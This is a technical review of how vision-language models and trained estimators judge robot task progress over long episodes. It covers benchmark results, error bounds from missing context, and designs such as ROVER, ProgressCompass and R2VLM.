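One of the best scores comes from a two-armed robot, so a second arm doesn't by itself make progress hard to estimate. But GVL did no better than random guessing on DROID, a large collection of ordinary household manipulation. Ma and colleagues looked at low-scoring DROID videos and found that many had camera angles that missed the robot's motion or largely hid the arm or the objects. They didn't mention duration as a cause.

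The images may still show the robot's progress. When Schroeder and colleagues ran both methods on DROID with Gemini-1.5-Pro, GVL scored 0.00 and ROVER scored 0.55. This is only weak evidence, because ROVER receives the frames in time order, which makes a high score easier to get.

Changing the model can affect the score more than changing the dataset. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o raised the score on D3Field by 1.24, twice the 0.62 gap between RT-1 and the two-armed tasks. Ma and colleagues say the two models differ mainly in how often they refuse to answer or break the required format. Each such response counts as −1. A low average on long tasks could therefore mean that the model gave fewer usable answers, not that it misjudged progress more often.

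Two other results come from the two-armed tasks alone, so the type of robot stays the same. Ma and colleagues recorded the demonstrations with four cameras, and without solved examples, GVL worked best with the front-facing camera at table level. Adding a solved example from the same task raised the median VOC to 0.37 and the share of positive scores to 90%. This closed about 40% of the gap to RT-1 without shortening the episodes.

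Length is also a poor predictor of GVL's scores on two-armed tasks. Ma and colleagues give folding a dress into eighths and removing three gears from a board as examples of long tasks, with average VOCs of 0.66 and 0.19. Opening a drawer is presumably much quicker than either, yet its VOC was only 0.09. Length may still contribute to GVL's low median, but these results don't show how much.

### Kitchen tasks of 10 and 20 seconds

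The kitchen videos by Schroeder and colleagues are better matched, because they all come from the same simulator and the main results all use the wrist camera. Of the 27 tasks, 22 involve a single action, such as closing a drawer or moving an object to the sink. The other five are composite tasks that require two to four actions, such as thawing food in a microwave or putting two items in a pantry.

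The composite videos have 60 frames instead of 30 at the same rate of about three frames per second, so they last about 20 seconds instead of 10. The comparison therefore resembles one half of a clean test, the half that varies episode length at a fixed frame rate. GVL processes twice as many images on the composite tasks, but ROVER still processes at most three at a time.

When the robot completed the task almost as an expert would, both methods' estimates correlated with true progress at near or above 0.5 in most task groups. GVL's estimates were much less accurate when the attempt was incomplete. Schroeder and colleagues conclude from ROVER's stronger results on the composite tasks that it handles longer videos better. They may be right, but those tasks also involve different objects and actions, so the advantage can't be attributed to length alone.

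The longer, composite videos also show completed tasks more often. Between one in five and one in three do, compared with one in seven pick-and-place videos. GVL does better on completed tasks, so this difference probably raises its scores on the longer videos and could hide some of the harm from length.

The reduced version of ROVER, which doesn't divide the task into subtasks, did well on quick tasks such as switching on an appliance, but the full version did better on pick-and-place tasks, which involve more subtasks. Both types of task use 30 frames and last about 10 seconds, and both versions of ROVER process at most three frames at once. The number of subtasks therefore seems to affect accuracy even when the duration and input size stay the same.

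### Episodes with up to 76 subtasks

Liu and colleagues tested models on much longer tasks, though they measured task length by the number of subtasks. AgiBot contains recordings of a real robot, with 1 to 16 subtasks per task, and Behavior contains simulated household activities with 4 to 76. The researchers gave PRIMO R1 and the other open models a fixed budget of 32 video frames. For models built specifically to estimate progress, they used the developers' recommended input settings.

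Of the 17 combinations of model and input settings, 11 had a higher MAE on Behavior than on AgiBot, and six had a lower one. The median change was an increase of about one percentage point. If each result were a coin flip, at least 11 of the 17 would be worse on Behavior about 17% of the time, so this is weak evidence that longer tasks are harder.

| Model | MAE on AgiBot | MAE on Behavior | MAE on RoboTwin |
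|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMO R1 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| ProgressLM, own settings | 18.8 | 16.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.0 | 20.5 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.6 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| VLAC | 15.1 | 23.1 | 33.0 |
| Robo-Dopamine, 3B | 18.8 | 42.2 | 17.0 |
| Robo-Dopamine, 4B | 16.1 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
| GVL with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 32.3 | 27.9 |

The 3-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine shows the largest increase, from 18.8 to 42.2. Length is one possible reason, but Behavior is also simulated, while AgiBot is real. A third dataset, RoboTwin, is simulated like Behavior, but its tasks have only 1 to 9 subtasks. The smaller Robo-Dopamine did far better on RoboTwin than on Behavior, as one would expect if length were the problem. But the larger version did almost equally badly on both, and VLAC did worse on the shorter RoboTwin tasks. Nine of the 17 results were worse on Behavior than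 on RoboTwin, about as many as expected by chance.

Liu and colleagues also used a fourth dataset, recordings of a humanoid robot doing real tasks with only 2 to 5 subtasks. Nine of the 17 had their largest error on this dataset. The tasks take place in settings such as hotels and factories, and PRIMO R1 was not trained on them. The unfamiliar robot and settings may have affected the error more than the number of subtasks did.

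Many of the models were also already so inaccurate that their results can't show much about the effect of longer episodes. If true progress values are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a program that always answers 50% has an MAE of 25. Seven of the 17 results on AgiBot were worse than that, as were ten on Behavior.

PRIMO R1 is accurate enough to make the comparison more informative, and its error rose by only 0.6 points from AgiBot to Behavior. The tasks behind these scores were absent from its training, but they came from datasets used in training. However, Liu and colleagues prepared about 235,000 training and test samples from Behavior, compared with 48,000 from AgiBot. Having more examples of the longer tasks may have offset their difficulty.

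If all subtasks count equally, PRIMO R1's estimates can be off by many more subtasks in a long task even when its MAE is almost the same. An error of 12.9 points corresponds to almost ten subtasks in a 76-subtask activity, while an error of 12.3 points in AgiBot's longest tasks corresponds to about two.

It's also unclear how much of a long episode each test query covers. Liu and colleagues cut their recordings into samples, about 24 per Behavior recording and six per AgiBot recording, so some queries may cover only a small part of a 76-subtask activity.

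### Does the video matter more in longer tasks?

PRIMO R1 normally receives an image of the starting scene, a video of what has happened since, and an image of the current scene. Liu and colleagues tested which of these inputs it needs by leaving some of them out.

| Input | MAE on RoboTwin, 1 to 9 subtasks | MAE on AgiBot, 1 to 16 subtasks | MAE on Behavior, 4 to 76 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 66.9 | 59.6 | 51.9 |
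| First and current images | 45.9 | 44.0 | 49.6 |
| Video only | 47.4 | 27.6 | 34.9 |
| First image and video | 45.4 | 24.9 | 32.6 |
| Video and current image | 40.2 | 25.0 | 27.6 |
| All three | 42.2 | 29.4 | 22.7 |

Without the video, the error rose by 4 points on RoboTwin, 15 on AgiBot and 27 on Behavior. The video therefore seems more useful in tasks with more subtasks, presumably because two still images can't show how many steps the robot took between them or in what order.

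The starting image had a less consistent effect. Adding it to the video and the current image lowered the error on Behavior by about 5 points, but raised it by 4 on AgiBot and by 2 on RoboTwin. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that long tasks need both images as reference points. But the three datasets also differ in robot and setting, so the result could have other causes.

The size of the errors is another reason for caution. With all three inputs, they are far above PRIMO R1's errors of 15.5, 12.3 and 12.9 in the main comparison, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. With only the current image, the MAE was above 50 on every dataset. If true progress was evenly spread, answering 0% every time would have done about as well or better. The model may have given extreme answers because the input type was unfamiliar. If so, adding the video could have helped partly by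 restoring the usual format, and not only by showing more of the task.

### When the longer videos are easier

In the R2VLM experiments, most models did better on the longer videos. Zhang and colleagues built their tests from ALFRED's simulated household tasks and Ego4D's first-person videos of people.

The maximum number of frames per query depended on what each model could handle. It was 32 for GPT-5 and most Qwen models, 16 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 8 for MiniCPM, with the same limits for both datasets. R2VLM and its variants instead process the video in four-frame clips and carry forward written notes about earlier steps.

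| Model | MAE on Ego4D, average 22 s | MAE on ALFRED, average 48 s | Correct subtask, Ego4D | Correct subtask, ALFRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2VLM | 19.3 | 2.2 | 32% | 92% |
| GVL, fine-tuned | 26.8 | 6.2 | 26% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26% | 51% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.2 | 16.3 | 22% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.9 | 24.9 | 25% | 34% |
| ROVER | 39.8 | 29.4 | 17% | 31% |
| InternVL3, 78B | 28.2 | 30.5 | 20% | 36% |

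The last two columns show how often the estimate fell within the current subtask's part of the scale. ALFRED also does better on this score, so its advantage doesn't depend on measuring error in percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues say that every model did markedly better on ALFRED than on Ego4D, but by MAE only 12 of the 15 models and variants did better at all, two of them by less than one point. The exceptions were LIV (the older image-based model) and both sizes of InternVL3. InternVL3 received up to 32 frames on ALFRED but only 8 on Ego4D, so its results on the two datasets also reflect different frame budgets.

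Longer videos probably don't make progress easier to judge. Zhang and colleagues point out that ALFRED has cleaner scenes and a fixed order of steps, while the people in Ego4D do the same task in different ways. Real rooms also contain more distractions. These differences outweighed any harm from doubling the average duration.

A separate training experiment supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation. They tested the same 7-billion-parameter model before and after training it on worked examples from one or both datasets.

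| Training data | MAE on Ego4D | MAE on ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 27.9 |
| Ego4D only | 23.0 | 19.6 |
| ALFRED only | 25.0 | 2.8 |
| Both | 22.7 | 3.0 |

Before training, the model's errors on the two datasets were almost equal. Training on ALFRED reduced its error on ALFRED by 25 points, while training on Ego4D reduced its error on Ego4D by only 5. The large gap in the final scores therefore seems to come from how easily the model learns each dataset. Even after training only on Ego4D, the model made smaller errors on ALFRED than on Ego4D, even though the ALFRED videos were twice as long and the scenes unfamiliar.

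Zhang and colleagues ran ROVER with Qwen2.5-VL-72B because Google had withdrawn Gemini-1.5-Pro. On both datasets, ROVER had a higher MAE than the same Qwen model reading up to 32 frames at once. In the kitchen experiments, however, ROVER outperformed the whole-video methods, including when the robot strayed from the successful path. The two tests used different models and videos, so ROVER's advantage in the kitchens may not hold for every model or kind of video.

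### Errors measured by duration

Zhang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of duration by grouping results by video length within Ego4D. They compared R2VLM with a version that was trained under the same settings but reads the whole video up to the current moment. The longer the video, the further the whole-video version's accuracy fell behind R2VLM's. They plot the errors without giving exact values.

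Longer videos may also contain harder tasks, so a rise in either model's error wouldn't prove that duration was the cause. The difference between the two models is better evidence because they judged the same videos. Long inputs seem to reduce accuracy here, which agrees with ROVER's frame-count test. But the difference may partly reflect training, since Zhang and colleagues report that long, variable inputs made the whole-video version inefficient to train.

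This experiment covers mostly short videos. The Ego4D videos average 22 seconds, so at most 7% of them could last more than five minutes, and the real share is probably much smaller. The experiment also varies duration but has no second run at a fixed frame budget, so it doesn't measure the harm from spacing frames further apart.

None of these studies reports VOC by duration, or any score for a group of episodes known to last more than five minutes. OpenGVL fixes the number of frames at 15, but it averages VOC over 50 episodes per dataset, which hides any difference between short and long ones. RoboValue's Memory-VOC uses longer episodes chosen because similar scenes recur in them, so a low score could come from repetition rather than length.

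Behavior allows a more direct test of how task length affects the scores, because its tasks range from 4 to 76 subtasks within one simulator. Some episodes may well last more than five minutes. Liu and colleagues could group their existing results by number of subtasks, but their paper doesn't include that breakdown.

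## Why do estimators lose their place even when they are given the whole history?

Suppose a robot has to press a button eight times. Just before the third press, its finger is above the button and a quarter of the task is done. Just before the seventh, the image looks the same, but three quarters are done. An estimator that sees only the current image can't tell these moments apart, and many that also receive earlier frames still don't.

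Models that control robots have the same difficulty. *UniMem* (2026) calls it perceptual aliasing, where two steps of a demonstration look nearly identical but require different actions. In *MemoryVAM* (2026), control models without memory sometimes completed single-step tasks, but their success dropped sharply when similar scenes could occur at different counts or after different histories.

### Three kinds of missing fact

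In the ProgressCompass paper (September 2026), Zhang and colleagues use the word "context" for the fact that the current image lacks. One of their tasks is to move three red blocks, from left to right and one at a time, onto a green mat and back to where each came from. It contains all three kinds of missing context that they distinguish:

- **A fact that has left the view.** While the robot carries a block back, the image doesn't show which place the block came from.
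- **The position in a fixed order.** While the middle block is moving, the image doesn't show whether the left block has already made its round trip.
- **The count of a repeated event.** The images just before and just after the robot puts a block down look almost the same, but progress differs.

They write the context at time t as

$$c_t = \phi(H_t \mid x, o_t)$$

where Hₜ is the set of earlier frames, x the instruction and oₜ the current image. The function φ stands for the work of turning the frames into the one fact that matters now. Earlier frames may show six separate presses, but the model still has to count them, and a moment later it may need a different fact.

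Zhang and colleagues show one progress curve for each kind of failure.

| Missing fact | Task | True progress | Estimated progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the view | Move three blocks to the mat and back | Rises with each of six steps | Falls back at each return |
| Fixed order | Insert three tubes in a set order | 33% after the first tube | 78% after the first tube |
| Repeated event | Press a button eight times | Rises by 12.5 points per press | Stays near one value for all eight presses |

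The first curve falls because the table looks much as it did at the start once the left block is back in its place, although a third of the task is done. The tube estimate is 45 points too high, as if the robot had already inserted the second tube. *RoboLongR* (2026) warns that a high progress estimate doesn't establish that the robot completed the earlier steps, so a robot could earn a reward for a later step after skipping the one before it.

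Each curve comes from a single episode that Zhang and colleagues chose as typical, so the curves can't show how often such failures happen.

### The smallest possible error from one image

Some of this error is unavoidable for a model that sees only the current image. If two moments look the same, the model has to give both the same estimate v. For true progress values p₁ and p₂,

$$|v - p_1| + |v - p_2| \ge |p_1 - p_2|$$

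so the average error over the two moments is at least half the gap between them. In the button task, the finger hovers over the button at 25% before the third press and at 75% before the seventh. The gap is 50 points, so the average error is at least 25.

| Estimate for both frames | Error at 25% | Error at 75% | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 35 | 15 | 25 |
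| 90% | 65 | 15 | 40 |

The bound is lower if one moment is more common. If the robot waits longer before the third press, and 80% of these frames come from that wait, the best estimate is 25% and the average error is 10 points. If all eight hovering moments are equally common, the bound is again 25 points. In that case, if these frames make up 40% of an episode, they add at least 10 points to its MAE.

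Zhang and colleagues assign each frame that needs context to one of the three kinds and add up the unavoidable errors. The total is a lower bound on the error of any model that receives only the instruction and the current image, whatever its size or training. Zhang and colleagues also give ProgressLM a demonstration, but the demonstration is the same for the third press as for the seventh, so in practice the bound applies to ProgressLM too.

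The same bound applies to a model that receives a fixed number of sampled frames whenever the sample misses the event that distinguishes two histories. It doesn't apply to a model that receives every earlier frame, because that model's input differs between the two moments. Experiments have to test whether such a model uses the difference.

### Five estimators on tasks that need memory

Zhang and colleagues built ContextProgress-Bench to test this. They selected 24 robot manipulation tasks from three collections, choosing only tasks whose progress can't be read from the current image. They sampled five episodes per task and marked 552 subtasks by hand, along with the context each one requires.

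The 120 episodes average about 600 frames and 4.6 subtasks. At 30 frames per second, an average episode would last only about 20 seconds, so the benchmark tests memory more than the ability to handle very long recordings.

Five estimators first scored whole episodes with the overall instruction. For the aided runs, Zhang and colleagues cut the episodes into subtasks and gave each clip its own instruction, which included the missing context. They placed the estimates on the whole-task scale in two ways, starting each subtask from its true starting value or from the model's final estimate for the previous subtask.

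The table gives the MAE of each run, with the rank correlation between estimates and time in brackets.

| Estimator | Whole episode | Subtasks, true starting value | Subtasks, model's own endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 15.59 (0.74) | 3.43 (0.98) | 4.66 (0.97) |
| ProgressLM | 17.95 (0.74) | 4.18 (0.99) | 16.70 (0.99) |
| VLAC | 24.43 (0.72) | 4.50 (0.97) | 17.13 (0.94) |
| Robometer | 25.42 (0.53) | 4.91 (0.93) | 11.39 (0.92) |
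| TOPReward | 30.95 (0.56) | 6.70 (0.90) | 9.42 (0.89) |

On whole episodes, always answering 50% would give an MAE of about 25, and three of the five estimators had errors about that large or larger. Estimators that received more frames per query didn't consistently have smaller errors. ProgressLM, which evaluates one image at a time, had the second-smallest error, while Robometer and TOPReward, which receive a sample of the episode so far, did worse. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that earlier frames are useless.

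Some of the models that Zhang and colleagues describe as reading the entire history received only part of it. Robometer received eight frames at a time. To show eight separate presses, a sample needs at least 15 frames, eight with the button pressed and seven with the finger lifted in between.

TOPReward had the largest error even though it received up to 96 frames, or about one in six, which should show most presses. Its true-or-false question about completion may be part of the reason. The correct answer is "no" after both the third press and the seventh, so the question doesn't require the model to count.

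### Why does counting fail?

Models also often miscount repetitions. *PushupBench* (2026) tested this on 446 exercise videos, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact count for only 42.1% of them.

In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) tested whether sparse sampling is the cause. They cut exercise videos into more than 32,000 clips, each containing an exact number of repetitions from 1 to 20. For clips with 7 to 13 repetitions, the best of seven general video models came within one of the true count 43% of the time, compared with 71% for ESCounts, a model built for counting.

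The researchers then fixed the number of frames per repetition, so clips with more repetitions also had more frames. At eight frames per repetition, the average error of Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 2.9 for five repetitions to 7.9 for 20. For Cosmos-Reason2-8B, the best general model, it rose from 2.5 to 4.6. Sparse sampling did increase error, since Cosmos-Reason2's error at 20 repetitions was 14.0 with one frame per repetition, but it can't be the whole explanation. The longer input may account for some of the rise at eight frames per repetition, because a clip with 20 repetitions had 160 frames, compared with 40 for five repetitions.

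Some of the count information missing from the models' answers is present in their internal values. Khoshnoodi and Bargal trained a linear classifier to predict the count from the values a model uses to produce its answer. On clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the classifier's average error was 3.5 for Qwen3-VL, compared with 13.4 for the model's own answers. Those answers clustered on a few numbers, largely regardless of the true count.

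The comparison gives the classifier an advantage, because it learned from 1,000 labelled clips and could only answer from 1 to 20. But a classifier trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing, and clip length explained only part of the accuracy of the one trained on correct labels. A progress estimator that gives eight presses the same value may therefore have some information about the count that doesn't reach its output, though none of these studies ran this test on a progress estimator.

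### How much does the right context help?

In the aided runs with true starting values, MAE fell by 77% to 82% for all five estimators, to between 3.4 and 6.7. The error was smaller for 93.3% of the subtasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the estimators are reliable once they have the right context.

Much of that drop is simple arithmetic. If an episode has 4.6 equal subtasks, each covers about 22 points of the scale. A program that knows the current subtask and always answers "half done" can be wrong by at most 11 points. If progress within the subtask is steady, its average error is

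$$\frac{25}{4.6} \approx 5.4 \text{ points}$$

This program uses no images, yet its error falls from 25 points on the whole episode to 5.4, which is better than TOPReward's 6.70 and close to Robometer's 4.91. The drop of 78% is almost the same as for the real models.

The guess would do somewhat worse if subtasks accounted for unequal shares of progress or if their number varied between episodes, so the figure of 5.4 is probably a little low. TOPReward may therefore be no worse than the program.

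Another way to see the problem is to measure the aided errors on the scale of a single subtask, by multiplying them by 4.6.

| Estimator | Error on the whole episode, in % of the episode | Error within a subtask, in % of the subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 15.6 | 15.8 |
| ProgressLM | 18.0 | 19.2 |
| VLAC | 24.4 | 20.7 |
| Robometer | 25.4 | 22.6 |
| TOPReward | 31.0 | 30.8 |

The estimators' error, relative to the length of what they were judging, was about the same for one subtask as for a whole episode. When they are given the true starting value, the same relative error is a smaller share of the whole-task scale. These figures assume equal subtasks, but only large differences between subtasks would change the pattern.

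The high rank correlations have a similar explanation. Always answering "half done" within the correct subtask produces a staircase that rises with time. For K equal subtasks, its rank correlation with time is

$$\rho = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{K^2}}$$

which is 0.98 for K = 4.6. Only ProgressLM scored higher, at 0.99.

The aided runs differed in more than the instruction. A subtask clip averages 130 frames instead of 600, so Robometer's eight frames were much closer together. Zhang and colleagues also used different sampling rates for several models and halved TOPReward's maximum number of frames. Because they cut the clips by hand, every clip ended just as the robot finished the step. A program that counts frames from 0 to 100% within each clip would therefore have had an error near zero on equal subtasks with steady progress.

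### When models chain their own endpoints

The runs with the models' own endpoints remove the true starting value but keep the short clips and the right instructions. In these runs, Robo-Dopamine kept about 90% of its improvement, TOPReward 89%, Robometer 68%, VLAC 37% and ProgressLM 9%.

ProgressLM's estimates were in almost perfect order, so the error was in their size. For example, in a task with five equal subtasks, a model's estimate might stop at two thirds of the way through each subtask instead of reaching 100%.

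| After subtask | True progress | Chained estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 40% | 27% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 53% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% |

The estimates always rise, but they fall further short with each subtask. With steady progress, the MAE is 16.7 points and the rank correlation is 1, close to ProgressLM's 16.70 and 0.99. Other patterns of error could produce the same scores. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about models that compare pairs of images, because errors can add up over a chain of many comparisons.

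Robo-Dopamine's strong result probably owes something to its input. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, designed it to receive images of the start and the goal, as well as images from before and after a change. It averages three estimates, one of which starts from the goal and works backwards:

$$\Phi_B(s_t) = 1 + \mathcal{H}(s_{\text{goal}}, s_t)$$

Here 𝓗 is the predicted change from the goal to the current scene, which is negative if the current scene is less advanced. In the aided runs, the goal image was the last frame of each clip. At that frame the current and goal images are identical, so 𝓗 should be 0 and this estimate should be 1. The model therefore received a picture of the finished step and a strong hint about where its estimate should end.

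Rescaling helped TOPReward in a similar way. If the score peaks at the end of the clip, the subtask's progress estimate ends at exactly 100%, however low the raw probability is. ProgressLM has neither advantage.

ContextProgress-Bench shows that current estimators can lose their place in a task even when they receive earlier frames. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from supplying the missing fact and how much from shortening the clips. Researchers could separate these effects with two tests that Zhang and colleagues didn't run. One would give a model the uncut episode along with the right fact, such as "this is the seventh press", and the other would give it the short clips with only the overall instruction.

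### Letting the model find the current subtask

A test by Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, avoids some of these problems because the model has to find its own place. The task, assembling a toy car, takes three to five minutes and has up to ten subtasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 first estimated progress on the whole task directly. It then received a list of the subtasks, picked the current one and estimated progress within it, with earlier subtasks counted as complete.

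The root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, fell from 1.58 subtasks with direct estimation to 0.52 when the subtask was picked first. On a ten-subtask scale, that is a drop from about 16 percentage points to 5. GPT-6 picked the right subtask 87% of the time without hand-cut clips or true starting values, though it was given the list of subtasks.

Cao and colleagues also combined different models for the two jobs. Here Grana, their own trained estimator, had no training on the car task.

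| Picks the subtask | Correct picks | Estimates progress within it | Error, in subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 87% | Grana | 0.49 |
| GPT-6 | 87% | GPT-6 | 0.52 |
| GPT-6 | 87% | Robometer | 0.62 |
| Grana | 69% | Grana | 1.38 |

Changing the model that estimates progress within the subtask altered the error by at most 0.13, while having Grana pick the subtask instead of GPT-6 raised it by 0.89. This is better evidence that losing the place causes most of the error than the ContextProgress-Bench result is. However, parts fitted to a car usually stay in view, so this task requires less memory than one with eight identical presses.

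Picking the subtask first helped less when models were trained on the task. Cao and colleagues trained two versions of the same small VLM on the same recordings of a model airplane task with nine subtasks. One estimated whole-task progress directly, and the other picked the subtask first. Picking the subtask first lowered the error by 17% after training on 15 recordings and by 13% after training on 100, compared with 67% for GPT-6 on the car without task training.

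## Which designs keep estimates accurate on long episodes?

GPT-6 made much smaller errors on the toy-car task when it picked the current subtask before estimating progress. Most designs for long episodes build on the same idea by keeping the video input short and carrying forward a small record of what the robot has already finished. ROVER and ProgressCompass prompt existing models to produce this record, while R2VLM, SARM, Grana and REMORA are trained to produce it.

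Suppose a robot spends ten minutes loading a dishwasher. It loads the plates, the bowls, the glasses and the cutlery, then adds a detergent tablet and shuts the door. Each of these five subtasks takes two minutes. If all five count equally, a design can compute progress as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k + q}{K}$$

where k is the number of finished subtasks, q is the progress within the current one, from 0 to 1, and K is the total number of subtasks. After five minutes, with half the glasses loaded, progress is (2 + 0.5)/5, or 50%. A model that misjudges q by a quarter is off by 5 points, but one that miscounts k by a single subtask is off by 20.

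### ROVER: splitting the task as the video plays

ROVER is a procedure that calls itself. On the dishwasher video it works like this:

1. The program gives the model the whole instruction and the first frame.
2. The model describes the frame. It then either estimates progress or names a smaller task, such as "load the plates".
3. If the model names a smaller task, the program opens a new line of reasoning that contains only that task and the latest frame. The model can split the task again, for example into single plates.
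4. Within a line, the program adds one frame at a time and keeps three: the subtask's first frame, the previous frame and the current one. The two older frames come with the descriptions that the model has already written.
5. When the model judges the subtask finished, the program closes the line and passes its last frame and description back to the line above, where the model names the next subtask.
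6. To get whole-task progress, the program divides each subtask's percentages by the number of subtasks and adds them to the value at which the previous subtask ended.

Schroeder and colleagues tested the window and the task splitting by removing each in turn. The window alone was enough for quick tasks, while splitting helped on tasks with several subtasks. In their text, they don't discuss the version that splits the task but has no window.

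Splitting an episode into subtasks probably matters more in a ten-minute task, such as loading a dishwasher, than in the paper's 10-to-20-second videos. Each new subtask gives the window a new starting frame, which shows the dishwasher as it was when that subtask began. Without splitting, the model would still be comparing the current scene with an empty dishwasher nine minutes in.

ROVER needs no labels or training, only a few examples of split tasks in the prompt. At one frame per second, the dishwasher video takes at least 600 queries with up to three images each. At 250 tokens per frame, that is about 450,000 tokens, three times as many as one query with all 600 frames, though each query stays short.

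The weak point is the decision to close a subtask, which nothing in the procedure checks. If the model marks the plates as done after loading only the first one, it starts looking for bowls too early, and its estimate jumps to at least 20% when true progress is only a few percent. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that unnecessary or invalid subtasks can leave the reasoning misaligned with the video. For example, if the model wrongly adds a sixth subtask, "rinse the plates", and counts it as done, it reports 33% after the plates instead of 20%.

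The tests in the R2VLM paper fit this weakness. On Ego4D's first-person videos, ROVER estimated total progress less accurately than the same Qwen model given the whole video. It was better at estimating how much progress changed from one clip to the next, with an average error of 6.5 points compared with 11.1 for whole-video input. ROVER seems to have tracked short changes fairly well but misjudged where each clip fell in the task.

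The risk of closing a subtask too early grows with the number of subtasks. In the ProgressCompass paper, Zhang and colleagues show that if each subtask has an independent chance α of closing too early, the chance of at least one such error is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^K$$

With α at 10%, that is 41% for five subtasks and 85% for 18.

### ProgressCompass: naming the step and checking it

ProgressCompass reduces this risk by having one model name the step and another decide whether it is finished. It has four components. Robometer estimates progress, with its weights unchanged. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Orienter, names the current step. A smaller Qwen model, the Verifier, checks whether the step is complete, and the same small model without images, the Navigator, runs the loop. For the dishwasher, the loop goes as follows:

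1. The Orienter looks at the current frame, counts the objects and writes a plan with a visible test for each step. A repeated action gets one step per repetition, so eight button presses would become eight steps.
2. It describes the next step in one sentence ("load the six plates into the lower rack") and states the expected outcome ("all six plates stand in the rack and none are left on the counter").
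3. Robometer scores only the frames since the step began. A high score, a peak before a lasting drop or the end of the video counts as a possible completion.
4. The Verifier compares three frames, from the start of the step, the middle and the possible completion. It describes what changed before deciding, and it rejects the completion if the evidence is uncertain.
5. If the Verifier accepts, the program records the outcome and the Orienter describes the next step. If not, the step stays open, with at most eight checks per step.

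If Robometer proposes completion too early for 10% of steps and the Verifier wrongly accepts 20% of those proposals, 2% of steps are marked complete too early. Over five steps, the Verifier reduces the chance of at least one such error from 41% to 10%.

On ContextProgress-Bench, the loop cut Robometer's MAE from 25.4 to 9.3 points and raised its rank correlation with time from 0.53 to 0.93. Robometer's MAE was 4.9 when given the correct steps and boundaries by hand, so the loop achieved 78% of the possible improvement. The 4.4-point gap is about a fifth of an average subtask in this benchmark. Most of the gap probably comes from times when the loop is on the wrong step, since the same model estimates progress within the step in both cases.

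Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error:

$$\text{MAE} \le \frac{\eta + \lambda}{K}$$

Here λ is the average error within a subtask when the system has identified the right step. The term η is the average penalty per frame for wrong steps. The penalty is 0 if the step is right, and otherwise one more than the number of steps by which the system is off. If the system is one step off in 10% of frames in the dishwasher task, η is 0.2. If λ is also 0.2, MAE is at most 0.4/5, or 8 points. If the plan is wrong, every frame counts as the largest possible error, so this limit is of little use.

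The expected outcome turned out to be essential. Zhang and colleagues removed it from the Verifier's input and then from the whole system.

| Version | MAE | Error at the end of each subtask | Stalled episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9.3 | 8.6 | 7 |
| Verifier doesn't receive the expected outcome | 17.5 | 17.2 | 40 |
| No expected outcome at all | 18.3 | 18.8 | 45 |

The plans had the same number of steps in all three versions, but without a stated outcome the Verifier failed to confirm a step much more often. A stall early in a long task causes a large error. If the Verifier never confirms that the plates are loaded, the estimate can't rise above 20%, even when the dishwasher is full and running. Over the ten minutes, the MAE would be about 32 points.

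The detergent tablet could also cause a stall. At most 128 frames cover the ten minutes, so the robot may drop the tablet into its tray and close the lid between two sampled frames. The frames would then give no clear evidence that the tablet is inside, and the Verifier should reject the step.

Processing takes 114.7 seconds per episode, or 39.5 seconds when episodes run in parallel, so even the faster setup probably takes about twice as long as the average video. This is fast enough for sorting recordings but too slow for a robot that needs a reward while it works.

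Zhang and colleagues also tested 15 cases in which the instruction didn't match the video. When the video stopped before the task was finished, ProgressCompass was off by 7 points on average, compared with 33 for Robometer alone and 50 for TOPReward. When the instruction belonged to an unrelated task, ProgressCompass correctly stayed at 0%. When the robot did more than the instruction asked, it was off by 16 points. These averages are rough because there were so few cases.

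### R2VLM: keeping a written record

R2VLM combines these jobs in one trained model. For each four-frame clip, it receives the instruction τ, the new frames vₜ and the record cₜ₋₁ from the previous clip, and it writes an updated record and an estimate:

$$c_t,\, p_t = f_\theta(\tau,\, v_t,\, c_{t-1})$$

Five minutes into the dishwasher task, the record might list the plates and bowls as finished, the glasses as under way, and the cutlery and tablet as still to come. The earlier frames are gone, so this text is the model's only record of them. The model can also merge, split or reorder the listed subtasks if the robot doesn't follow the plan the model first guessed.

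Zhang and colleagues trained the model on about 25,000 videos whose steps already had start and end times. A language model turned those times into written records, so people didn't have to write them. The researchers paired some videos with a false instruction that matched only the first few steps. For example, if the instruction for the dishwasher video were "load the plates and bowls, then wash the pots", the progress label would stop rising at 40%. This teaches the model to check the video against the instruction instead of raising its estimate over time regardless.

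After learning from these examples, the model improved further through reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \left( R_{\text{bin}} R_{\text{MAE}} + \alpha R_{\text{improve}} + \beta R_{\text{finish}} \right)$$

The bin reward is 1 if the estimate falls within the right subtask's share of the scale, 0.25 if it falls in a neighbouring share and 0 otherwise. At a true value of 50%, an estimate of 55% gets 1, 65% gets 0.25 and 85% gets 0. The bin reward is multiplied by the accuracy reward, so an estimate in the wrong subtask always reduces the model's reward. The improvement reward is higher when the error is smaller than it was for the previous clip, which encourages the model to reduce its error from one clip to the next. Removing the improvement reward raised MAE on ALFRED's simulated household tasks from 2.19 to 2.42, more than removing the bin or accuracy reward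 did.

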